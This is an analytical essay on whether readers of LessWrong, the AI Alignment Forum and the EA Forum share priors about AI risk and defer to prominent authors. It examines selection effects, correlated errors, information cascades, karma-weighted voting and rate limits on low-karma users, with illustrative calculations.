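# Audience homogeneity, shared priors and deference in online alignment communities

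## The charge and the forums it concerns

LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) are linked discussion websites where much writing on AI alignment first appears. AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. Many who write about it there worry most about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. Their posts often reach readers without going through an academic journal or conference. Instead, readers vote on the posts, and the votes help decide how many other people see them.

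Critics say this audience judges ideas poorly because its readers already agree about AI risk, defer to a few prominent authors and rarely hear from machine-learning researchers who doubt the danger. As a result, they argue, weak ideas are accepted and good ideas from outside do not spread.

### Three linked forums

LessWrong is the oldest of the three. Between 2006 and 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about 700 blog posts on how to reason well, which readers call the Sequences. In 2009 he opened LessWrong for people who wanted to discuss them. Its official subject is still rationality, meaning ways of thinking that lead to true beliefs and good decisions more often than others do. But its lead moderator writes in a guide for new users that Yudkowsky founded the site partly in the hope that rationality would help people think about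 AI, and that the current team's main motive is to make powerful AI turn out well.

LessWrong's activity had shrunk to a fraction of its peak by 2015, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site, and a full-time team relaunched it in late 2017. The Berkeley nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure now runs it. Lightcone's leader, Oliver Habryka, reported in December 2025 that almost twice as many people had visited the site that year as in previous years. Many come for AI, and one user commented under the guide on LessWrong that most posts are now about AI and that "rationality" had become a fairly inaccurate description of the site.

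The Alignment Forum is smaller and more specialized. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, it launched on October 29, 2018, as the successor to the Agent Foundations Forum, which started around 2015. The LessWrong team built it for 50 to 100 members, most of them researchers at organizations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, or people who worked with those researchers. Only members can post there without review, but everything they post also appears on LessWrong, where any user can comment.

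The AI Alignment Forum's developers wrote in their launch announcement that two decades earlier they might have started a journal or a conference, but that a forum promised faster and more comprehensive peer review. Company blogs already carried alignment research, but the few dozen people in the field couldn't use them to answer one another. The developers also wanted newcomers to have somewhere to learn. Habryka estimates that in 2017 understanding the field from public material took more than 200 hours, if it was possible at all, because a handful of researchers shared the main ideas in conversation. By 2020, he says, 20 to 30 hours with the best posts was enough. According to the AI Alignment Forum's own count, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by 2021.

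The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good with limited money and time. AI is one of its causes, alongside global health and animal welfare. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the forum, which shares many users with LessWrong and for years used the same software. *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), a farewell post by the head of the forum's team, mentions a move to a new codebase and puts staff time spent on the forum in 2026 at just over one and a half full-time positions.

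Readers of all three sites vote posts and comments up or down. The sum of those votes is the item's karma, and a user's karma is the total earned from everything they have written. Karma affects what other readers see, and users with more of it can cast heavier votes. LessWrong's moderators advise people to upvote whatever they want to see more of, which may include a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Comments also have a separate agreement vote. The EA Forum copied this feature from LessWrong, and according to its manual, agreement votes change neither the author's karma nor the comment's visibility. Posts on LessWrong have no agreement vote, according to the guide, so an upvote on a post can reflect approval of its conclusion or its reasoning.

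LessWrong users also share a preference for stating beliefs as probabilities, such as 1 percent, rather than in phrases like "extremely unlikely". A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before weighing a new argument or piece of evidence. People with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a new experimental result is four times as likely if advanced AI is very dangerous as it is if advanced AI is fairly safe. A reader who began at 50 percent for "very dangerous" should move to 80 percent, while one who began at 1 percent should move to about 4 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree about whether the danger deserves much attention. On a forum where almost everyone begins near 50 percent, an author seldom has to defend that starting point.

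### What the critics say

Carla Zoe Cremer set out a detailed version of the complaint in 2020, after five years' experience of effective altruism. She criticised "value-alignment", a quality that people in the movement looked for in colleagues, donors and recruits. (The term does not refer to AI alignment.) She could find no concise public definition of it, but thought that in practice it meant agreement with the movement's basic values, methods and priorities. Members welcomed disagreement over details, but someone who disagreed about fundamentals could seem inefficient to work with.

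In Cremer's account, the preference for like-minded people has an innocent origin. A group that wants to do the most good per dollar saves time when it does not have to argue about first principles. But such a group probably also shares assumptions that its members do not recognize as assumptions, and none of them finds the alternatives plausible enough to investigate. She argued that the movement's admiration for intelligence made this worse, because members trusted the conclusions of leaders they regarded as exceptionally clever. A member puzzled by a leader's choice could not easily tell whether the choice was wrong or the member had missed something, and risked looking slow by objecting. Leaders also funded and hired people who thought as they did. Cremer feared that, as a result, less and less serious criticism would reach the people who most needed it.

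Cremer was describing deference, which means adopting another person's judgment because it is theirs, without assessing the reasons oneself. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the arguments alone, leaving out what others believe. Deference is often sensible, as when a patient takes a doctor's advice. It misleads when people present borrowed beliefs as their own assessments, because ten people who have all copied one expert then appear to have reached ten separate judgments.

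Cremer's most concrete evidence came from surveys of moral views. In 2019, 81 percent of the effective altruists who responded leaned toward consequentialism, the view that the results of an act determine whether it is right, and 3 percent toward deontology, which starts from duties and rules. The figures for professional philosophers were 23 and 25 percent. Cremer acknowledged that effective altruists might be more accurate than philosophers. The alternative was that recruitment, a shared reading list or group pressure had produced their agreement. She based the rest of her argument on her own observations, and said that data on how members think were scarce and that she did not know how far the mechanism operated in practice. One commenter objected that the admiring remarks she cited as signs of reverence were normal courtesy in a public question-and-answer session. She was also writing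 about the movement as a whole, and survey answers about moral philosophy are weak evidence of what readers of an AI forum believe about AI.

Celia Ford made a similar complaint about AI safety research in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in Transformer on December 4, 2025. Transformer covers the politics of advanced AI and has a financial tie to the field. Ford discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI.

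Ford describes a field in which a young researcher can train, find funding and publish within a small social world. Researchers and funders cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends or partners. She argues that people in those conditions may mistake groupthink for truth. Ideas get less scrutiny than they deserve, research concentrates on a few topics, and some outsiders come to distrust the field. Ford finds the discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum detailed, quick and conducted in good faith to a degree that traditional venues rarely match. But she also says that LessWrong has a history of endorsing unsubstantiated claims about how AI systems will behave, and that some established academics have lost respect for it as a result.

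One of Ford's examples is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. Academic researchers on language processing have complained that newcomers to this work ignore the mainstream literature and rediscover known methods. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has attributed interpretability's popularity to the leadership of the AI company Anthropic and to associated grantmakers. If Hendrycks is right, the influence came through money and jobs, and it could have happened without any voting on forum posts. Much of Ford's evidence is of this kind, and it bears more directly on the field's independence than on the judgment of forum readers.

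Some of the worry comes from inside the forums. The former head of the EA Forum's team wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that she no longer trusted the community to be good at correcting itself. She also noted that drama attracted the most engagement and produced the worst comment sections. These are impressions from years of watching the forum closely, and she gave no measurements of how often it failed to correct an error.

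### What the defenders say

Shared assumptions save time, and every specialist group relies on them. LessWrong's moderators compare their site to a mathematics conference, where speakers take calculus for granted, and they send newcomers to the Sequences to learn the site's "culture and shared assumptions". They add that users may question commonly held positions, preferably after reading the existing arguments. Cremer herself granted that a group could get little done if it kept debating the value of the scientific method. The comparison with calculus holds less well for AI risk, because mathematicians all accept calculus, while competent machine-learning researchers dispute how likely an AI catastrophe is.

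History also supports the defenders. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Ford that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone recruiting for a religion. Researchers who met that response could not reasonably be expected to wait for university departments and established conferences to accept them. Conferences were also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of the safety research organization Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

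This is a better explanation of why the forums exist than of why researchers should still depend on them. Saphra now calls safety a very hot topic in academia, and applications to MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Several readers replying to Ford's article in Transformer thought the field had already opened up. One wrote that most MATS participants publish at a main conference. Another called the critique a few years out of date because training programs now recruit well beyond the old circles. This reader also doubted that academia would look any less insular in a fair comparison. Neither gave figures, but the question about academia is a good one, because the critics rarely compare the forums with another research community.

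Habryka defends LessWrong by its results. He lists subjects that its users took seriously early, including deep learning, the COVID pandemic and the failure of many published findings to replicate. He also says that ideas from the site have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. The list appears in a fundraising appeal and contains only successes, so it cannot show how often the site was enthusiastic about ideas that didn't work out. The site's influence makes the dispute more important but doesn't settle it, since a forum that reaches such people can also spread its mistakes to them.

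Some evidence also suggests that people in the field agree less than outsiders suppose. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected and a field split on many important questions. Seventeen experts are a small sample, and they are not the forums' readership. People can also disagree sharply about strategy while sharing the prior that the danger is large.

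### Five claims to test

The charge consists of five claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Both sides tend to treat it as a single claim, although parts of it could be true without the rest. For example, a forum's readers might hold similar beliefs only because people with those beliefs chose to join, which would be a selection effect and would require no pressure from votes or famous authors. Readers who agree with each other may also be right.

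1. Readers share priors about AI risk. Surveys would support this if forum users' probabilities clustered much more tightly than those of machine-learning researchers in general, and would count against it if the two groups were about equally spread out.

2. Voting rewards agreement. The claim gains support if posts that challenge the majority view earn less karma than equally well-argued posts that endorse it, and loses support if the two earn about the same.

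3. Readers defer to prominent authors. The best test is to show people the same text with and without a well-known name, since a higher rating for the named version would point to deference and equal ratings would count against it.

4. Skeptical machine-learning researchers, meaning those who give existential risk from AI a low probability or a low priority, stay away. Their absence from posts and comments, in comparison with their numbers in the field, would support the claim, and regular participation would undermine it.

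5. Shared priors, voting, deference and the absence of skeptics change which ideas spread. It would count in favor if ideas of similar merit traveled further when they suited the majority or came from insiders, and against if outside ideas caught on as readily and users dropped favored ideas once the evidence turned.

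## What theory predicts when readers share priors and defer

A forum can fill up with people who agree, and go on to misjudge ideas, even if every reader reasons sensibly. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have described several ways this can happen, and most can be explained with a short calculation. The numbers for forum readers are illustrative. They give the size of an effect under stated assumptions, not its actual size on LessWrong.

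### Selection

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, of whom 1,000 worry about existential risk from AI and 9,000 do not. One in five of the worried researchers reads a forum on the subject, as does one in a hundred of the others. The forum then has 200 worried readers and 90 unworried ones, so 69 percent of its readers are worried, compared with 10 percent of the field, even though the forum has not changed anyone's mind.

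The result depends on the ratio between the two reading rates. The odds of worry in the field are 1 to 9. Because worried researchers are 20 times as likely as others to read the forum, the odds among readers are 20 to 9. If they were only five times as likely, 36 percent of readers would be worried.

A selection effect of this kind does harm only when readers treat the agreement around them as evidence. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, C. Thi Nguyen imagines a believer in the Paleo diet who chooses trusted peers because they believe in it too. Even if each peer reached the belief independently, their agreement should count for far less than usual, because the believer chose them for it.

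A survey taken at one moment cannot separate selection from persuasion. The same 200 worried and 90 unworried members would appear if 290 researchers had joined at random, 29 of them worried, and the forum had then persuaded another 171. To distinguish the two, we would need to know what people believed before they joined. Even if selection explains the split, it doesn't settle who is right, because researchers who have studied the question most closely may be both more worried and more likely to read about it.

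### Priors

Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the experimental result moved one reader to 80 percent and another to only 4. The rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an argument has a likelihood ratio of 3. It moves a reader who starts at 25 percent to 50 percent, because odds of 1 to 3 become 3 to 3, but it moves a reader who starts at 1 percent only to about 3 percent. The second reader would need five independent arguments of that strength to pass 50 percent. An author who judges a post by how many minds it changes would therefore think well of the argument on a site with readers like the first and poorly of it on a site with readers like the second, and would learn little about the argument from either reception.

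Priors also affect whom a reader trusts. Suppose a reader thinks an unfamiliar author is equally likely to be well informed, and right nine times in ten, or uninformed, and right half the time. The author writes that advanced AI is very dangerous. If the reader already gave that claim 80 percent, the chance that a well-informed author would make it was 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For an uninformed author it was 0.5. The reader's confidence that the author is well informed rises from 50 percent to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60 percent. If the reader gave the claim 20 percent, the chance that a well-informed author would make it was only 0.26, and confidence in the author falls to about 34 percent.

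Both readers move toward the author's view, one from 80 to 90 percent and the other from 20 to 37. But the first reader now trusts the author more, and would give the author's word on an unrelated question a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, compared with 1.8 for the second. Neither has made a mistake. On a forum where most people share a prior, authors who also share it will gain a reputation for reliability and skeptics will lose one, without any ill will. Readers make a mistake if they then cite the author's reputation as fresh support for the claim that earned it.

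Nguyen admits to using such tests. If someone supports therapy meant to change sexual orientation, he discounts their views on all social and moral topics. He argues that nobody could find their way among thousands of specialized fields without such shortcuts.

### Correlated errors

Agreement among many people seems reassuring because their individual mistakes ought to cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet expressed this idea mathematically in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents a version in which each member of a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and one member being right doesn't make another more or less likely to be right. The chance that the majority is right then grows with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each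 voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time in a group of three, about 75 percent in a group of 11, and about 98 percent in a group of 101.

Independence rarely holds, even when voters never speak to each other. They may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or started from the same hypotheses, and any of these can mislead them all at once. Suppose 101 readers see the same body of evidence. Three times in four it points the right way, and each reader has a 70 percent chance of judging correctly. One time in four it is misleading, and the chance is 30 percent. Each reader is right 60 percent of the time overall, and the majority is right only about 75 percent of the time. Adding a million readers would not raise the majority's figure, because most readers will judge wrongly whenever the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann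 (2012) proved a jury theorem for such cases, in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups.

A simple formula gives the cost of correlation when people estimate a quantity instead of voting. Suppose *n* readers make equally accurate estimates and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average, a measure of how far it tends to miss, is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of a single reader's estimate. For *m* independent readers it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

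*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a group of correlated sources is equivalent to. With an illustrative correlation *r* of 0.3, 10 readers count as about 2.7 independent ones and 100 readers count as about 3.3, so the additional 90 add very little. The limit for any number of readers is 1/*r*, or about 3.33.

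Correlations above 0.3 are common between experts' opinions. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. Each had the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Studies of economic modeling found correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. These numbers can't be used directly in the formula, which uses correlations between errors, because good forecasters also agree when they are all tracking the truth. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, the correlation between the pieces of information that experts use plays a central part in making their opinions alike, even if the experts never talk to each other.

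Condorcet's result can survive some correlation between voters. In 1992, Krishna Ladha dropped the assumption of independence and showed that the majority's probability of being right still approaches certainty as the group grows, if the average correlation between pairs of voters is low enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of voting rules, provided that the average covariance between voters, a closely related measure, becomes small as the group grows. A forum that gives every newcomer the same introductory reading would have trouble meeting that condition, because each new member would be about as correlated with the rest as the last.

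### Deference and information cascades

Deference produces correlation more directly. In a hypothetical group of ten forum users, one prominent author puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40 percent, and six others defer to the author and give the same number. The remaining three think it through for themselves and say 5 percent. The average of the ten reported numbers is 29.5 percent, but the average of the four independent views is 13.75 percent. The author's view has seven-tenths of the weight in the first average and a quarter in the second. Nobody who sees only the ten numbers can detect the deference, and the group loses whatever independent impressions the six would have contributed.

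The higher average could still be the better one if the author knows much more than the other three. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) note in *Independent Opinions?* that if most people blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than that leader. Nguyen accepts, however, that agreement based on deference can be evidence when people have good reasons for choosing whom to trust. Most scientists who accept climate change have never analyzed the data, but their agreement is still evidence because they know how to recognize competent climatologists. Whether forum users choose their authorities that well is an empirical question.

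People can also copy each other when nobody is an authority. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave the classic account of how an information cascade begins. In their example, a referee who hears that two other journals have rejected a paper has some reason to reject it too, whatever the referee thinks on reading it.

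In their model, shown here with illustrative numbers, readers decide one after another whether to endorse or reject a claim that began with even odds. Each reader forms a private judgment that is right two times in three, and can see what earlier readers decided but not why. The first reader follows their own judgment, so the second can work out what it was. If the second reader's judgment agrees with the first's, they make the same choice. If the two judgments conflict, the evidence is balanced and the second reader tosses a coin.

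| First reader's judgment | Second reader's judgment | Probability | Their public choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4/9 | Both right |
| Right | Wrong | 2/9 | Both right (1/9) or split (1/9), by coin |
| Wrong | Right | 2/9 | Both wrong (1/9) or split (1/9), by coin |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1/9 | Both wrong |

In total, the first two readers both choose correctly with probability 5/9, both choose wrongly with probability 2/9, and split with probability 2/9. If the third reader sees two endorsements, these favor the claim by odds of 5 to 2. A private judgment that the claim is false counts 2 to 1 against it, which still leaves odds of 5 to 4 in favor. So the third reader endorses the claim regardless of their private judgment. The fourth reader learns nothing from that choice and faces the same odds, so they endorse the claim too, as does everyone after them.

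After a split, the first two choices cancel out and the third reader starts afresh. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability (2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29 percent. It is right 71 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 67 percent that one person would manage alone. A majority vote among 101 such readers who had judged separately would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. There is a 95 percent chance that the copying has started by the time four people have chosen.

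Someone who is only slightly better informed than the others can set off a cascade immediately by speaking first. The second reader then has reason to drop their own judgment, and everyone else follows. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that later readers would be better off if the first person were slightly less accurate than the others, because the second reader would then think independently. A group might learn most if its best-informed members spoke last, but Bikhchandani and colleagues found it hard to imagine how that order would arise spontaneously. On a forum, a well-known author who comments within the first hour is in the first person's position.

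Cascades are also easy to break. Because a cascade rests on the judgments of about two people, one new piece of public evidence, even if slightly weaker than a single reader's private judgment, can make the next reader reconsider. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private judgments are right three times in four, the group ends up in the right cascade 81 percent of the time without public evidence, and 98 percent of the time with an average of ten public releases per thousand people. A forum that promptly circulates rebuttals and experimental results should therefore recover from many of its early mistakes. Experiments are needed to measure whether, and how much, visible votes cause herding.

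### When less communication helps

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, found conditions in which researchers should hear less from each other. He begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. They put the chance that it is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. The two who favor it try it, and both happen to get mildly discouraging results. When all four pool the results, their probabilities fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. Nobody now prefers the new treatment, so nobody tries it, and no further evidence can correct the mistake. The chance of this happening is 16 percent. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, she would have stayed at 56 percent and run another trial.

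Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbors' results, and in others everyone saw everything. The fully connected groups were much faster, but the rings found the better treatment more often because a run of unlucky results in one part of the ring could not discourage the whole group.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) reran the simulations over a wider range of conditions and found that small changes could eliminate the ring's advantage. Zollman had given the treatments success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent. In groups of ten, the ring's lead shrank to less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent. In groups of 100 with Zollman's original rates, the ring succeeded in every run and the fully connected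 group in 99.12 percent of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Less communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, little data and nearly equal options, and otherwise only slowed the group down.

Alignment research includes problems of both types. Researchers can repeatedly test whether an interpretability method works on existing models, and a forum that spreads each result overnight helps with such questions. Data on whether a line of research will matter for systems nobody has built is much harder to get. If a field gives up on such a line after a few discouraging posts, it may never find out. The forums' distance from academia may have helped, since a small group kept working on alignment while most academics considered it fringe. By the same logic, the field benefits from skeptics who pursue approaches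 that forum readers have dismissed.

Rosenstock and colleagues would prefer some researchers to be stubborn enough to keep testing an unpromising option, and groups to demand more evidence before they settle a question, but they do not recommend that anyone ignore good data.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

A homogeneous forum may lack outside views because its readers never come across them or because they don't believe them. Nguyen calls the first condition an epistemic bubble and the second an echo chamber. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that researchers have used both terms inconsistently and summarizes Nguyen's distinction as one between exposure and trust. A bubble can form by accident, for example when people get their news from friends they chose for other reasons. In an echo chamber, members share core beliefs that include reasons to distrust anyone who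 rejects them.

The two conditions need different remedies. If forum readers rarely see work by skeptical machine-learning researchers because nobody links to it, a guest post or a debate may be enough. But if readers have already heard that such researchers deny the danger to protect their careers, a skeptical post seems to confirm it, and readers put more trust in whoever told them. Nguyen takes this idea from the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls it evidential preemption. It works just as well on a skeptic who has heard that alignment researchers exaggerate the danger to attract funding.

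Data on what people read can show whether they are in a bubble but not whether they are in an echo chamber, because members of an echo chamber may read a lot of outside material and dismiss it all. Evidence that LessWrong users follow the machine-learning literature would therefore count against the claim that they are in a bubble, but it wouldn't rule out an echo chamber.

Nguyen suspects that most echo chambers serve someone's power, though he does not think they have to. The earlier calculation about trust shows how a milder version could arise from priors alone. It is milder because the reader still gives a distrusted author's word some weight, so enough contrary evidence would eventually change the reader's mind. A member of an echo chamber may instead become more confident after seeing the same evidence.

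### What written arguments change

Most of these models leave out the reasons people give, which are the main content of a forum. Readers in a cascade see that others endorsed a claim but never learn why. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a case where everyone can also see the private information of those who went before. People who follow the majority then still add their own evidence to what the group knows, and a long enough run of contrary evidence changes the group's view. A forum comment such as "I upvoted this, but the second experiment doesn't support it" also shares evidence that the upvote alone would hide.

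The three economists also cite Lee (1991), who found that groups generally reach the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions instead of two. A reader who lowers an estimate from 70 to 60 percent reveals a doubt that a yes-or-no choice would hide. LessWrong users' habit of stating probabilities should therefore protect them somewhat against cascades, in a way that upvotes and downvotes do not.

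Discussion makes people's judgments more alike, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it also gives each person more to go on and usually makes them more accurate. In the formula for correlated errors, the gain in accuracy can outweigh the harm from higher correlation. Suppose, again for illustration, that ten readers estimate a percentage with a typical error of 20 points and a correlation of 0.3. Their average has a typical error of about 12 points. If discussion doubles the correlation to 0.6 but cuts each reader's error to 12 points, the error of the average falls to just under 10. The encyclopedia adds that discussion can also spread misleading evidence and give bad opinion leaders more influence, so the gain is likely but not certain.

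Condorcet's jury theorem also assumes that all voters answer the same question and that it has a correct answer. An upvote may reward a post's reasoning rather than its conclusion, so high karma is not a majority vote that the post is true, and the jury theorems apply to it only loosely.

Written reasons don't prevent selection, and even someone who reads a whole argument starts from a prior. They do weaken deference and cascades if people read them and can judge them. Someone who cannot check a proof has to rely on whoever did. A user with an hour to read and fifty new posts to choose from must pick by title, author and score before seeing the arguments. At that point the user knows what earlier readers chose but not why, much as in the cascade model, and never checks their judgment of the posts left unopened.

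## How the voting rules work and what vote data show

A post's score on LessWrong and the EA Forum is a weighted sum of votes. A single click casts an ordinary vote. Holding the button down on a computer, or tapping twice on a phone, casts a strong vote, whose value grows with the voter's karma. According to LessWrong's FAQ as of September 2026, LessWrong weights votes this way because users who have earned the community's respect and trust should have more influence than new users.

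### How much a vote weighs

jimrandomh and other LessWrong users have written up the table of weights. As of April 2025, an ordinary vote was worth 1 point, or 2 from anyone with at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote ranged from 1 point for a newcomer to 16 for someone with 500,000 karma. The selected rows below also show how many accounts stood at each of the higher levels, going by LessWrong's list of its 50 top users in June 2026.

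| Karma needed | Ordinary vote | Strong vote | Accounts at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | not listed |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | not listed |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | not listed |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 | not listed |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 | at least 24 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 | 19 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| 175,000 or more | 2 | 14 to 16 | 0 |

Yudkowsky, with 163,110 karma, had the heaviest vote. Only 26 of the site's 185,779 accounts could cast a strong vote of 10 points or more. If all 50 people on the list strongly upvoted the same post, they would add 486 points, the same number as 486 newcomers would. But they don't all think alike, and the 26 include Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has written at length about his disagreements with Yudkowsky. The list doesn't show how often its members vote, so we can't use it to work out what share of the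 points they cast.

If two users with 10,000 karma each strongly upvote a post and twelve newcomers downvote it, the upvotes add 18 points and the downvotes subtract 12. The post gains 6 points although the voters opposed it six to one. The result depends on who casts strong votes. With ordinary upvotes, the two senior users would add only 4 points, and the post would lose 8. If the twelve newcomers had 10 karma each and cast strong downvotes, they would subtract 24 points, more than the two strong upvotes add.

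Neither forum appears to have published figures on how often people cast strong votes. One LessWrong user reviewed six weeks of their own voting and reported casting strong votes on no more than 1 or 2 percent of comments and strongly upvoting between 5 and 25 percent of posts. The same user often casts strong votes during community controversies. If others do the same, vote weighting matters most in disputes, when a score is least likely to reflect how many people took each side.

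### The feedback loop

When votes are weighted by karma, approval can build on itself. Upvotes raise an author's karma, which makes the author's own votes count for more on later posts. The strength of this effect depends on how fast a vote's weight grows with karma.

As an extreme case, suppose everyone in the earlier hypothetical forum of 200 worried and 90 unworried readers strongly upvotes every post they agree with and ignores the rest. With equal votes, a worried author's post would earn 2.2 times as much karma as an unworried author's. If each vote counted in proportion to the voter's karma, the ratio would rise to about 5 for the next round of posts and 11 for the round after that, and keep growing.

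LessWrong's scale is roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of karma adding about one point to a strong vote. If the 90 unworried readers have 2,500 karma each and the 200 worried ones have 5,500, their strong votes are worth 7 and 8 points. The ratio of worried to unworried points is then (200 × 8) / (90 × 7), or about 2.5. Raising the worried readers' karma to 2.5 times that of the unworried readers wouldn't change this ratio, because their strong votes would still be worth 8 points. If everyone used ordinary votes, which are worth 2 points for both groups, the ratio would be 2.2, the same as the ratio of readers. On these assumptions, most of the imbalance comes from who joined the forum, and the weighting adds a little.

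The scale is somewhat steeper near the top, where going from 25,000 to 100,000 karma is two doublings but adds three points. Posts by established authors also start with more points before any reader votes, because LessWrong gives each new post its author's strong upvote by default. A post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9 points, while a newcomer's starts at 1.

### From score to front page

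For years, LessWrong ranked posts on its front page mainly by score and age. Its FAQ says the formula is the one used by Hacker News, a technology news site. The formula usually given for Hacker News divides a post's score by (age in hours + 2)^1.8, so a day-old post needs about eight times the score of a six-hour-old post to rank beside it. A post that gets few votes in its first hours therefore drops out of sight before many readers arrive, while posts that stay visible keep collecting votes.

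A post's score and age now have less influence on whether logged-in users see it on LessWrong's frontpage. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* (2024) announced a list in which half the posts come from the old ranking and half from a recommendation engine. The old ranking also gives a default bonus to posts on rationality and "world modeling", which the team added when posts on AI, the site's most popular subject, seemed likely to crowd out everything else.

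The recommendation engine learns from what users click, read and vote on. In an early test it raised the click rate by 20 to 30 percent, but mostly by showing people the posts with the most provocative titles. The developers found that votes did little to correct this, because people seldom voted and did so on such posts at least as readily as on others. They instead required half of the recommendations to be more than a year old. In May 2025 LessWrong began testing a new feed, which Lightcone Infrastructure later gave to everyone in place of a chronological list of recent discussion.

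Moderators also influence what people read, in ways that a study of karma alone would miss. According to the FAQ, they admit a post to the front page only if it is relevant to the site's main interests, is not tied to recent events, and tries to explain rather than persuade. Other posts stay out of the default list. Each week they also choose about three posts to feature, which as of January 2025 went by email to more than 30,000 subscribers.

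### Agreement votes

LessWrong added agreement votes to comments in mid-2022, and the EA Forum followed that September. If users keep agreement votes separate from karma votes, a strong argument for an unpopular view should get high karma and low agreement.

Users replying to the EA Forum's announcement disagreed about whether people would vote this way. One user could not imagine strongly disagreeing with a comment and still wanting more people to see it. Another replied that the first user's comment was a good example, because it was mistaken but deserved an upvote for its contribution. Several people wanted agreement votes on posts too.

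Both forums display the two scores beside each comment, so a researcher could measure how strongly they correlate. A weak correlation would be good evidence that users separate quality from agreement, but a strong one would be harder to interpret because accurate comments deserve both kinds of vote.

### Limits on users with low karma

Downvotes can also restrict how much someone writes. In June 2023 LessWrong began automatically limiting users based on their total karma and their recent karma, which is the net karma from their last 20 posts and comments. These were the main limits as of January 2025:

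| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 comments a day and 2 posts a week |
| Total karma of −1 or lower | 1 comment a day and 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent karma of −5 or lower, from at least 4 downvoters | 1 comment a day |
| Recent karma of −15 or lower, from at least 4 downvoters | 1 post a week |
| Karma of −30 or lower over the past month, from at least 5 downvoters, with negative total karma | 1 comment a week |
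| Recent karma of −60 or lower, from at least 5 downvoters, with negative total karma | 1 post every four weeks |

One angry user can still restrict how often someone comments, despite the minimum number of downvoters meant to prevent this. A frequent commenter will probably have four downvoters already, even if most readers like their comments. If that person's recent karma is 4, one strong downvote from a user with 10,000 karma lowers it to −5, which triggers the limit of one comment a day.

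The user bhauth hit the limits and complained that a few strong downvotes from people in an argument could trigger them. A member of the LessWrong team agreed that the test for separate downvoters was not good enough and, after looking at bhauth's comments, thought the system probably should not have limited bhauth. Another commenter from the site believed that very few people were affected but had not checked the number.

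In LessWrong's announcement, the developer who designed the limits also responded to the complaint that people lose karma for disagreeing with the majority. The developer thought this sometimes happened but usually wasn't why people lost karma. In the developer's experience, readers tend to upvote good posts whichever side they take, and good dissenting posts often do best. For a long time the site's most upvoted post was Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). But Karnofsky was already well known, so his success is a poor guide to how an unknown critic would fare.

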